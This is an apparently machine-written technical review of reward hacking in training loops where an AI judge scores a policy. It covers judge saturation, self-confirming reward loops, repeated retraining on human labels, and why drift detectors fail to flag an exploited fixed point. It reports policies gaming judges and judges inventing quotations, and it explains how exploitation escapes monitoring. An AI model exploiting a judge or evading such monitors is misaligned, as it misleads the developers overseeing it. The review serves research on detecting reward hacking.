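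Some judges reach this state early because they give high scores readily. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, uses the term "score saturation" for judges that rate each translation separately and frequently give the maximum score. It addresses this by having the judge compare the candidates in a group with one another.

Exact ties and near ties affect training very differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the overall size of the score differences doesn't affect the advantages. If seven answers get a 4 and one gets a 3, the advantages are 0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the one, exactly as they would be if seven got 0.90 and one got 0.89. When a judge with a coarse scale stops discriminating between answers, their scores tie and the policy stops changing. With a fine scale, noise in the judge's scores still produces full-sized updates, and the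 policy can drift while its average score stays level.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties in two ways: the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, and the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. In a group with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still provides a training signal because its rewards are not all identical. Both measures can show that a policy has no reward differences left to learn from, but they don't identify the cause.

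When a judge stops distinguishing between outputs, the policy stops changing only if the judge's score is the sole reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with whether the trace leads to successful execution. If the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, that score doesn't affect their ranking, and the policy trains on execution alone. The judge's scores would then be flat while the policy was still changing.

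*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a recorded case of saturation during training. The model in training grades other models' responses by answering YES or NO for each item on a list of criteria. A copy of the same model, refreshed after every training step, scores the grading from 0 to 4, and that score is the entire reward. The grader is the policy, and the copy, which the paper calls a "checker", is the judge. No human labels enter the reward, but the team used human-verified labels for 100 prompts to monitor both roles.

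In the main run, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and no KL penalty, the judge improved at first and then got worse. Its scores matched those implied by the human-verified labels in 21.5% of cases at the start, 48.2% at step 130, and 36.0% at the end of the run, step 200. In the outputs the team examined from steps 160 to 200, the judge was giving uniform 3s and 4s to mediocre gradings, so the spread of scores within groups collapsed and the policy had little left to learn from. The judge also sometimes made up quotations to justify a high score, or wrote so much that it reached the output limit before giving a score.

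The analysis is qualitative, and Liu, Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many groups had become uniform. The policy also had not settled by step 200. Between steps 130 and 200, its accuracy on the hardest criteria rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, while its accuracy on the full list fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below the 92.1% it had before training. The run is evidence that a judge can lose its ability to discriminate while it is in use, and that this can happen as the policy gets worse outside a narrow area, but it is weaker evidence about where such a run would settle.

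### When policy and judge agree with each other

Sharing parameters between the policy and the judge caused a problem in an earlier version of the same system. The judge answered YES or NO, as the policy did, and the reward was the share of YES answers. An update that made the policy more likely to write YES therefore did the same to the judge. Over the training steps the team compared, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.729 to 0.730. When the judge used a scale from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 0.724 to 0.787. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues do not claim that this scale prevents every shortcut.

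Training is easier to follow when a model learns from a vote among its own answers. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that match it. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a single question on which the model is right with probability p, and treats all wrong answers as one. If p starts above one half, it rises to 1, and if it starts below one half, it falls to 0. For example, with seven attempts and p = 0.4, the right answer wins the vote only 29% of the time, so training mostly rewards the wrong one. That lowers p and makes the right answer even less likely to win the next vote. At both end points, all attempts agree and earn the full reward, so the scores are the same whether the model has settled on the right answer or the wrong one.

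With more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can win without a majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start, unless something pulls the policy back toward variety. A wrong answer that starts with a 30% share therefore beats a correct one that starts with 29%. The paper also calculates how strong a pull toward equal probabilities is needed. With ten possible answers, a coefficient of 0.1 is enough to keep an undecided policy from settling on one, but once one answer holds half the probability, the required coefficient is 0.278. Above that value, the policy always ends up giving all ten answers the same probability, which is also a fixed point and amounts to guessing.

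*RECURSE* tests this kind of reward by replacing the judge's scores with agreement among the policy's own gradings. Accuracy on the hard criteria rose from 60.8% to a peak of 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%. In another run, with the judge frozen at its initial parameters, accuracy on a set of medical conversations rose from 82.5% to a peak of 85.0% and ended at 76.0%. Both runs left the model worse than before training by at least one measure, though neither result proves that the policy had settled.

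A second model helps if it makes different errors. In *Co-RL*, two models label each other's answers, and both converge on the right answer if their probabilities of being right add up to more than 1. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and the other model has the reverse pattern, so each averages 55%. A model that trains on its own votes ends up right on only the half where it started at 90%. But the two probabilities add up to 1.1 on every question, so *Co-RL* predicts that both models will be right on all of them if they train on each other's votes. By the same reasoning, two models whose probabilities add up to less than 1 will lead each other to the wrong answer.

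Using several judges offers less protection when they make the same mistakes. Zhou found that self-play pushed wrong answers toward ones that several judges all accept. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list self-confirming loops as a characteristic failure of self-improving systems. They also report that demonstrated gains tend to be larger when the evaluator is closer to a formal verifier and further from the model's own opinion.

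### Does retraining on human labels solve the problem?

If an exploit earns a high score, people will mark it down, the next judge will learn to do the same, and the policy will have to find another way to score well. On this view, training settles into an exploited equilibrium because developers stop collecting labels.

Wolf and colleagues frame the argument as performative prediction, with the judge as the learner. A judge with parameters φ induces a distribution D(φ) over prompts and the responses a policy writes after training against that judge. The judge is performatively stable if retraining it on D(φ) yields φ again. They use "over-optimisation" to mean reward hacking against a learned judge, and they argue that a stable judge is not over-optimised, because the policy has already exploited it as far as it can and the judge still predicts the labels on the resulting outputs as well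 as any judge of its kind could.

This is a strong claim, because it would mean that their loop has no exploited equilibria. It depends on the labels being right and the best judge of its kind being good, and the definition of stability doesn't guarantee either.

A loop may also never reach a stable judge. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the data distribution to change gradually as the judge changes. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails when the policy trains with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), because a small change in the judge can lead to a very different optimal policy. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.025, raising the judge's score for exploits from 0.82 to 0.92 raises their share of outputs from 11% to 87%. Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 in their experiments, where a score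 advantage of only 0.001 would multiply an output's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum, though training may stop well short of it. A larger λ makes the response more gradual but also holds the policy closer to where it started.

If convergence is not guaranteed, retraining might remove one exploit after another without ever running out of them. Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this happens. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating training on human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the judges had 70 million or 160 million, and the "gold" model that stood in for human labellers had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected new labels for pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they compared the judge's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 new instructions. They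 ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its reference, while the policy kept optimising the judge's score. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance in all variants that restarted the policy from its original parameters. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and no tested configuration had eliminated over-optimisation by the fourth. Average scores also understated the problem, because the full distributions of judge and gold scores still diverged in every round as the policy moved far from its reference.

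Their design choices mattered too:

- Judges that learned from the labels of all rounds did best. Using only the latest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave smaller gains.
- Averaging the judges from several rounds gave no clear advantage over using the newest one when the judges were small. With larger judges, combining them came close to the best method.
- Restarting the policy from its original parameters in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's parameters did not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

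Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to the narrow range of outputs that a policy produces after training for too long. Such a policy may stay at a fixed point even after the judge is corrected, because it no longer samples the better outputs that the new judge would reward.

Lost variety may also make the labels less useful. This could partly explain why old labels helped, although Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of data. A labeller comparing two responses can penalise an exploit only if the other response is honest. When 96% of outputs are exploits, about 8% of random pairs are mixed, with one exploit and one honest response, or roughly 80 in a round of 1,000. If λ in the example were halved again, to 0.0125, about 4 pairs in a million would be mixed. Almost every comparison would then be between two exploits, and a judge trained only on those labels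 could not learn whether exploits are worse than honest answers.

The experiment largely supports the objection, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining over-optimisation was a fixed point or would have kept shrinking. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the gold model was correct by definition, so it had no errors for a policy to exploit.

### What an exploited equilibrium needs

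An exploit can persist only if something prevents corrections from reaching the judge. A frozen judge gets no corrections, and one that learns from its own verdicts or the policy's gets corrections that contain the same errors.

A judge trained on fresh and accurate human labels may still be unable to distinguish some right answers from wrong ones that look the same. Suppose 60% of these look-alikes are right. If the judge has to pass or fail each answer, it makes the fewest mistakes by passing them all. The policy then has a pass rate of 100% and an accuracy of 60%, and more labels won't change either number. An exploited equilibrium in the strict sense, where most passes are errors, also requires training that favors leniency. If training treats rejecting a right answer as nine times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the judge will pass any group of look-alikes in which more than 10% are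 right. A judge that reports a probability instead of a verdict would avoid this particular problem, since it would do best to score each look-alike 0.6, which is correct on average.

The remaining possibility is that the labels are wrong. Wang and Huang give the example of raters who struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones. Like labellers who favour long answers, these raters pass their bias on to every new judge, and the policy learns to flatter. The judge, policy and labels can then agree perfectly. Under Wolf and colleagues' definition, the judge would be stable and not over-optimised because it predicts the labels correctly, but measured against true quality, the policy is exploiting it.

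### Quality that the evaluation leaves out

So far the exploits have been distinct outputs that a judge overrates. Wang and Huang describe a more gradual failure, in which an agent does less and less of whatever the evaluation ignores. They adapt an economic model from 1991 in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They start from five axioms:

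- Quality has at least two dimensions, such as clarity and correctness.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's total effort is finite.
- An agent with several tools that work together has extra dimensions of quality for the interactions between tools, and their number grows with the square of the number of tools.

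The main theorem uses the first four. Effort on a dimension raises quality on it, with diminishing returns. The developers give dimension i a true weight w_i, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a reward weight r_i. The agent behaves as if it were maximising quality weighted by a mixture of the two. Its weight is h·r_i + (1 − h)·w_i for a covered dimension and (1 − h)·w_i for an omitted one, where h, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives its behaviour. Relative to the true weights, the agent undervalues the omitted dimensions most. Because total effort is fixed, the agent shifts effort away from them, and total quality ends up below the best the same effort could have achieved.

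Suppose the tutor's judge rewards clarity with a weight of 1 and ignores correctness, although both have a true weight of 1. Quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of one unit of effort gives the highest total quality, 1.41. With h = 0.8, the agent's weights are 1 for clarity and 0.2 for correctness, so it spends 96% of its effort on clarity and has no reason to change that split. Total quality falls to 1.18, while the judge's score rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

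The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. With h = 0.1 in the same example, the agent still puts too little effort into correctness, but total quality falls by only about 0.1%. The result that reward hacking is inevitable covers both this harmless case and the serious one, so developers can't use it to determine which they have.

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny the first four axioms, but the model needs more than the second one states. They argue that a judge with a single score captures only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But a single score can be the true weighted sum of all dimensions, and an agent that maximised that score would divide its effort perfectly. The harm comes from evaluations that ignore a dimension or weight it wrongly. Nearly every real judge does this, but that doesn't follow from the number of scores it produces.

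One of their results appears to be mistaken. They propose to predict distortions before deployment with an index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight, and they claim that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If the reward weight for clarity in the example were 0.9, its index would be 0.92, but clarity would still get 95% of the effort, far more than the ideal 50%. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

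The distortion is also smaller in many real cases than in the model, because the model's agent can improve each dimension separately. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning may improve both coherence and accuracy, in which case rewarding coherence also improves accuracy somewhat. This weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the two always improve together.

The fifth axiom supports the claim that, if every pair of an agent's tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. As the number of tools grows, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number. This conclusion assumes that developers must pay to evaluate each dimension separately. A test of whether the agent completed the whole task can catch faults in many interactions at once,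 though it will miss damage it doesn't check for.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, though they note that this is unproven.

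## Why do drift detectors fall silent at a fixed point?

Suppose the tutor's judge passes 95% of exploits and 70% of honest answers, as in the example with the KL penalty. Over 100,000 scored answers, the share of exploits climbs steadily from 8% to 96%, and then training settles. The pass rate rises from 72% to 94% and stays there, while true quality falls from about 0.65 to below 0.13. A drift detector monitoring the scores could raise an alarm during the rise or after it.

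*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already uses a detector on rewards in this way. It treats an alarm as a sign that past experience may be out of date, and leaves the response to a separate step.

### What the detectors compute

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a test that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up how far the scores fall short of a reference mean. If x_t is 1 when the judge passes answer t and 0 when it fails it, the version for falling scores is

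S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + μ − x_t − k)

where μ is the reference mean and k is a small allowance, called the slack, that stops minor deviations from accumulating. The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With μ = 0.72 and k = 0.02, each answer lowers the sum by 0.02 on average while the pass rate stays at 0.72, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the pass rate drops to 0.60, each answer adds 0.10 on average, and the sum reaches h = 50 after about 500 answers. Reversing the signs of μ and x_t gives a version for rising scores. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the rising version to find adversarial text inside prompts, and takes the last time the sum was reset to zero as an estimate of when the change began.

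The closely related *Page-Hinkley test* usually measures deviations from the average of all scores so far instead of from a fixed number, so its reference follows the scores with a lag. It raises an alarm when the accumulated deviation has moved more than h from its most extreme earlier value.

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the *drift detection method* (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It tracks a classifier's error rate. After i examples, p_i is the share the classifier got wrong, and its standard deviation is

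s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. The classifier then retrains on the examples that arrived since the warning. One of the original tests reversed the correct classification of every point partway through the stream. A neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it.

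That test used real errors because the true labels were available. On the tutor's dashboard, the closest substitute for an error is an answer the judge marks as failing, so DDM would track the judge's grades for the tutor.

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent values that grows as long as they look alike. It considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and declares a change if the two averages differ by more than

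ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

Here n is the length of the whole window, m is n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), and δ limits how often the detector raises false alarms. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the oldest values until no split shows such a difference, so developers don't have to guess how fast the data will change.

### The null hypothesis is "no change"

Each of these procedures tests a null hypothesis and raises an alarm when the data contradict it. CUSUM tests whether the mean still equals the reference, Page-Hinkley whether recent scores have the same mean as earlier ones, DDM whether the error rate has risen above its best level, and ADWIN whether the older and newer parts of the window have the same mean. None of these hypotheses is about quality, so all four would hold even if the tutor had always been wrong and the judge had always passed it.

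Gama and Medas's team also ran DDM on census data from a single point in time, where the correct classification should not change. DDM never declared drift, which they reasonably took as evidence that it resists false alarms. Declaring no drift would have been just as correct if the classifier had been poor.

An alarm also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) give the example of a factory that tests the strength of its metal beams. A change in the distribution of strengths may mean that a problem is developing or that a new manufacturing technique is working. They also point out that for any finite sample size, there are different distributions that no test can tell apart. Silence therefore means only that any change was too small for the detector to find.

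More sensitive tests still check only for change. KSWIN, a detector reviewed in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compares whole distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. When scores of 7 are replaced by equal numbers of 5s and 9s, as in the earlier example, the gap is 0.5. With 100 scores in each window and a significance level of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.21, so KSWIN would raise an alarm where a test of the mean would not. But neither test would raise an alarm if the distribution had been bad from the start.

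### Alarms set for falling scores

Most monitoring is meant to catch deterioration. The dashboards Li describes, for example, alert a team when the average score falls. Reward hacking raises the average, so it doesn't trigger these alerts. In the example, the CUSUM for falling scores stays near zero throughout the rise, because the average answer pushes the sum down harder as scores rise.

DDM has the same bias. Its theory assumes that a classifier's error rate falls as it learns from a stable distribution, so DDM treats a falling error rate as normal. As the judge fails fewer of the tutor's answers, DDM keeps lowering p_min. Several later detectors share this design. For example, EDDM measures the average distance between errors and raises an alarm when this distance shrinks well below its record high. If the policy exploits the judge, failed answers become rarer and the distance grows,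 so EDDM raises no alarm.

A long rise can make DDM less sensitive to a later fall, because p_i is an average over all the answers since the last alarm. At the end of the rise, the tutor's fail rate is 0.06, but its average over the first 100,000 answers is 0.17. After another 100,000 answers at 0.06, the average is 0.115. The true fail rate could then almost double to 0.11, and p_i would still be falling. RDDM, a later version, discards old examples to avoid this problem.

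Developers could use a detector that responds to changes in both directions, as ADWIN does, but it would raise alarms whenever training succeeded. *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (2025) notes that ADWIN detects changes whether or not they are beneficial, and that a falling error often just means that a model is adapting. It therefore adds a filter that counts only deterioration as drift. This is sensible when the errors are real, but on a judge's scores the same filter would remove the only alarm that reward hacking is likely to cause.

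Keeping the alarm for rising scores would give developers a reason to check for hacking, but it wouldn't confirm hacking, because an honest tutor that improved from 0.72 to 0.94 would also trigger it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses other evidence along with the judge's scores, and dates the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward is large and shortcuts are visible in the high-scoring outputs.

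### Slow change between adjacent windows

Even a detector that responds to rises can miss one that is slow enough. The tutor's pass rate rises by 0.22 over 100,000 scores, or 0.0022 per 1,000. Suppose the detector compares each window of 1,000 scores with the 1,000 before it. Around the middle of the rise, where the pass rate is 0.83, the standard error of the difference between the two windows is

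√(2 × 0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

Between neighbouring windows, the pass rate changes by about an eighth of the standard error of their difference. If the detector raises an alarm at three standard errors, about 0.29% of comparisons will set it off while the pass rate is rising, compared with 0.27% when nothing is changing. The pass rate can therefore go from 0.72 to 0.94 without any two neighbouring windows differing enough to set off the alarm.

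Longer windows help a great deal, because the difference between neighbours grows while the standard error shrinks:

| Scores in each window | Difference between neighbours | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.0075 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.0053 | 4.1 |
| 25,000 | 0.055 | 0.0034 | 16 |

A long window responds late to a sudden change, so Kifer and colleagues run several pairs of windows of different sizes in parallel.

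They also consider it crucial to keep the reference window fixed while the other window slides forward. If the tutor's reference stays on the first 1,000 scores, the difference reaches three standard errors after about 26,000 scores, when the pass rate is 0.78, and exceeds 13 standard errors by the end of the rise. CUSUM also benefits from a fixed reference. Ignoring random variation, the version for rising scores, with μ, k and h as before, would raise an alarm after about 16,000 scores. Page-Hinkley with the same slack and threshold would need about 28,000, because its reference rises with the scores.

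ADWIN also detects the rise. While its window is short, the rise within it is too small to detect, so the window keeps growing. In a steady rise, the averages of the older and newer parts differ by half the total rise across the window, wherever the window is split. With δ = 0.002, this difference first exceeds the threshold when the window holds about 31,000 scores, at a pass rate of 0.79. Only detectors that compare short, neighbouring stretches of scores have difficulty with the slow rise.

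### How the reference comes to contain the exploit

A detector that catches the rise soon stops raising alarms. In the method of Kifer and colleagues, an alarm clears the windows, and the next scores become the new reference. With windows of 1,000 and an alarm at three standard errors, the tutor's rise would set off about four alarms, at pass rates of roughly 0.78, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92. The last reference window would then contain scores from when the pass rate was 0.92 and 88% of the answers were exploits. The final pass rate of 0.94 is less than two standard errors above that reference, so no further alarm is expected.

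ADWIN discards old scores more gradually. While the pass rate is rising, ADWIN drops the oldest scores in the window because they differ from each new batch, so the window stays at about 31,000 scores. Once the pass rate levels off, the window grows again with scores of around 0.94, and ADWIN drops some of the remaining older scores because they differ from the new ones. Eventually the window holds no scores from before the pass rate reached about 0.90, by which point 80% of the tutor's answers were exploits.

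Drift detectors forget old data by design, and for most uses this is right. A fraud model should not learn from last year's fraud, and *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) defends forgetting in the evaluation of such models because it gives more reliable estimates of current error. But in an agent-judge loop, the oldest scores came mostly from honest answers, so a detector that discards them loses its only comparison with a policy that exploited the judge less.

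A log of past alarms would preserve some of this information. Someone reading it would see that the pass rate had risen four times in a row and could ask why, whereas the detector's current output would show only that nothing had changed recently.

Because the detectors no longer compare scores with the original baseline, they also raise an alarm when developers repair the judge. Suppose 96% of answers are exploits, and the new judge rejects all of them while still passing 70% of honest answers. The pass rate drops from 0.94 to about 0.03, which sets off every detector described here and might lead a team that trusts the detector to undo the repair.

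### Near the ceiling

Further exploitation can raise a pass rate of 0.94 by at most 0.06, and small increases are harder to detect. With the threshold above, ADWIN would need about 580 scores, half from before the change and half from after it, to detect a sudden jump from 0.72 to 0.94, but about 95,000 to detect one from 0.94 to 0.96.

Part of this difference comes from ADWIN's formula, which allows for the worst possible variance. Pass rates near 1 vary less from window to window, and a test that accounted for this could detect the smaller jump at three standard errors with about 4,300 scores. But no statistical refinement helps once the policy replaces accepted right answers with accepted wrong ones, because the pass rate stays the same, as in the earlier comparison of weeks 1 and 6. At a pass rate of exactly 1, any further decline in true quality that the judge misses leaves the scores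 unchanged.

A graded scale can delay this problem, but it has a ceiling too.

### Nothing left to detect

At the fixed point, the distribution of scores is stationary, so the detector's null hypothesis of no change is true and any alarm is false. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on ADWIN's false alarm rate, so it will usually stay silent under these conditions. A better detector would not help, because a perfect one would never raise an alarm here.

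Unlike the other silences, this one occurs because the scores have stopped changing. Developers might detect the transition by lengthening a window, keeping an old reference or adding an alarm for rising scores, but none of these methods can find a change once there is none. The same is true of a detector that monitors the policy's outputs instead of its scores, if the outputs have also settled. What such unlabelled data can reveal about quality is a separate question.

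### A test on streams with feedback

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) studies how drift detectors perform when a model changes its own data. The paper calls such change *performative drift* and change from any other source *intrinsic drift*. An ordinary detector can't tell the two apart. If a spam filter's data shift, spammers may be adapting to the filter, or people may be writing different emails.

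CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection separates drift caused by predictions from intrinsic drift by running an experiment on the stream. For a stretch of data, it replaces the classifier's predictions with a fixed pattern. In the basic version, the pattern divides one feature into two regions and predicts class 1 in one and class 0 in the other. The two predictions swap after a set number of cases, called the trial length, and keep swapping at that interval until the stream ends. If predictions influence the data, the mix of cases should shift one way under one pattern and the other way after the swap, a schedule that intrinsic drift is unlikely to follow.

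For each trial and each class, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and records how their density changed. It sorts these changes into two groups, depending on whether the pattern's predictions were right or wrong, and compares the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, a standard rank test. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

Gower-Winter and colleagues found no existing datasets with known performative drift, so they built a generator. It spaces the centres of small clusters evenly along one feature that runs from −1 to 1. Each of the two classes has 100 centres according to the main text, but 1,000 according to the appendix's list of parameters. Each centre starts with a random weight between 0 and 1, and the generator draws each new case from a centre with probability proportional to its weight. When the prediction for a case matches the target for its class,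 its centre's weight increases by σ, the strength of the feedback. Such cases therefore become more common, which makes the loop self-fulfilling. Each run produced 100,000 cases, with a default trial length of 1,000. The team varied σ from 0 to 0.1 and repeated every setting 50 times.

On these streams, the checkerboard test detected performative drift more often as the trials got longer, because the feedback had more time to build up before each swap. Without feedback, it gave false detections in 0 to 20% of runs across all the experiments. Sudden intrinsic drift did little harm unless the changes came more often than the swaps. Gradual intrinsic drift also did little harm in the tests, but Gower-Winter and colleagues note that if a cluster moves from one region into the other during a trial, the test may mistake this for feedback or miss feedback that is present.

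They then tried ADWIN and DDM, each with two classifiers. One guesses at random, so its predictions don't push the stream in any consistent direction. The other, the *threshold classifier*, predicts class 1 when the feature is above 0 and class 0 otherwise. Neither detector worked reliably with the random classifier, which is unsurprising because it causes no performative drift.

With the threshold classifier, ADWIN reliably detected the drift at every strength except the weakest, σ = 0.0001, and did better than the checkerboard test. There is little drift to detect at the weakest setting because, with 100 centres per class, the weights initially total about 100 and 100,000 cases can add at most 10. At σ = 0.1, they can add up to 10,000.

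DDM failed in every scenario because it responds only to a rising error rate, and the threshold classifier's error rate falls as the feedback continues. The classifier gradually fills the stream with cases it gets right, so that most cases above 0 belong to class 1 and most below 0 to class 0. An agent-judge loop is similar in that training fills the stream with answers that the judge passes. Unlike the threshold classifier, whose errors do become rarer, the tutor only appears to make fewer errors.

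### Detection before the stable state

The most relevant result for a settled loop comes from an experiment in which the checkerboard pattern and a classifier shared the stream. Each case went to the classifier with a fixed probability and to the pattern otherwise. With the random classifier, the test kept working well until the classifier handled more than about 75% of the cases. With the threshold classifier, detection collapsed much earlier:

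| Share of cases given to the threshold classifier | Runs in which the checkerboard test detected drift |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 99% | 2% |

Gower-Winter and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation. The threshold classifier soon pushes the stream into a state where nearly all cases match its predictions. They compare this state to the performatively stable states of Perdomo and colleagues. They conclude that a detector has to catch performative drift before the model causes a stable state, because the drift stops once the distribution of incoming cases is constant.

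Dividing the feature into narrower regions slowed the saturation, because the pattern then always contradicted the threshold classifier on some of its cases. Detection stayed at 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, but was still only 12% when it handled half.

For detectors that only observe, the conclusion follows from the definition of a stable state, so it doesn't depend on this experiment, but the evidence is weaker for tests that intervene. The falling detection rates in the table come from the checkerboard test, not ADWIN, and the generator may exaggerate the decline. Its weights only grow, so late in a run with strong feedback, a trial of 1,000 cases can barely change the balance between centres. In a loop whose data respond only to the model now in use, earlier deployments don't weaken a trial's effect in this way. In Miller's example, a single trial deployment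 at the stable point showed whether a better model existed.

The streams also differ from judge scores in that they consist of features with true class labels. Gower-Winter and colleagues classify ADWIN as a feature-based detector. In an agent-judge loop, the counterpart of those features would be the tutor's answers, so ADWIN's success doesn't show that it would do as well on pass rates. The classifiers also followed fixed rules, whereas a policy keeps learning during training. The feedback was artificial even on the three real datasets. The checkerboard test was nearly perfect on two of them except when feedback was weakest, but it failed on the third, credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions belonged to class 1.

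Intervening has a cost as well, because the checkerboard pattern has to give some people wrong predictions on purpose. In a follow-up, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out how many interventions a simpler test needs. It assigns predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and checks whether the prediction affects the outcome. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, the number needed in each group at a 5% significance level is about

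N = 3.841 × (2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

If a prediction of default raises the chance of default from 50% to 60%, the test can detect the effect with about 190 people per group. If it raises the chance only to 51%, the test needs about 19,200 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the interventions available. In their simulations, even 10,000 interventions per group failed to reveal feedback when the two probabilities were nearly equal.

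## How much does a flat score stream say about quality?

A drift detector may raise no alarm at either an honest fixed point or an exploited one. The scores themselves are also an ambiguous measure of quality, because the tutor's pass rate depends on the judge as well as on the tutor. This is true even when a product has enough users to collect millions of scores and measure the pass rate very precisely.

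### Two loops with the same pass rate

Let q be the true share of good outputs. A judge that accepts or rejects each output has a *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of good outputs it accepts, and a *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of bad outputs it accepts. Its pass rate is

p = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR

Two very different loops can have nearly the same p:

| | Honest loop | Exploited loop |
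|---|---|---|
| True share of good outputs, q | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Good outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs | 0.921 | 0.194 |
| Bad outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs | 0.018 | 0.744 |
| Pass rate, p | 0.939 | 0.938 |

The pass rates differ in the third decimal place only because the example uses round numbers. With an FPR of 0.28, the honest loop's pass rate would also be exactly 0.938. If the prompts are independent, each verdict in either stream would then be a pass with probability 0.938, so the two streams would have the same distribution. A longer stream gives a better estimate of the pass rate, but that rate is the same in both loops, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help distinguish them.

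The pass rate does not *identify* q in the statistical sense, because one equation has three unknowns. A pass rate of 0.938 is compatible with every value of q. The outputs could all be bad, with the judge accepting 93.8% of them, or they could all be good, with the judge wrongly rejecting 6.2%.

Graded scores have the same problem. Their distribution is a mixture of the score distributions for good and bad outputs, in proportions q and 1 − q. Someone who knew both distributions could work out q, but the stream contains only the mixture. Training against the judge also tends to make the two distributions more alike, because it favours bad outputs that score as well as good ones.

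Zhou rearranges the identity to give the *judge-truth gap*, the pass rate minus the true share of good outputs:

p − q = (1 − q)·FPR − q·(1 − TPR)

The gap can't exceed 1 − q, so a policy that is right 94% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.06. This limit is reassuring only if we already have evidence that q is high.

An upper limit on the FPR is more useful. If the judge accepts at most a share f of bad outputs, then q is at least (p − f)/(1 − f). At a pass rate of 0.938, this minimum is 0.94 for f = 0.02, 0.91 for f = 0.30 and 0.79 for f = 0.70, but only 0.38 for f = 0.90. A formal proof checker has an FPR close to zero, so a high pass rate implies high quality on whatever the checker tests. With a learned judge, what a high pass rate implies depends on how often the judge accepts the policy's current mistakes, which can't be determined from the score stream.

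### Correcting the pass rate

If developers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the identity for q:

q = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges and estimates the TPR and FPR from a *calibration set* of outputs with true labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its large-sample distribution, which exists only if the TPR and FPR differ.

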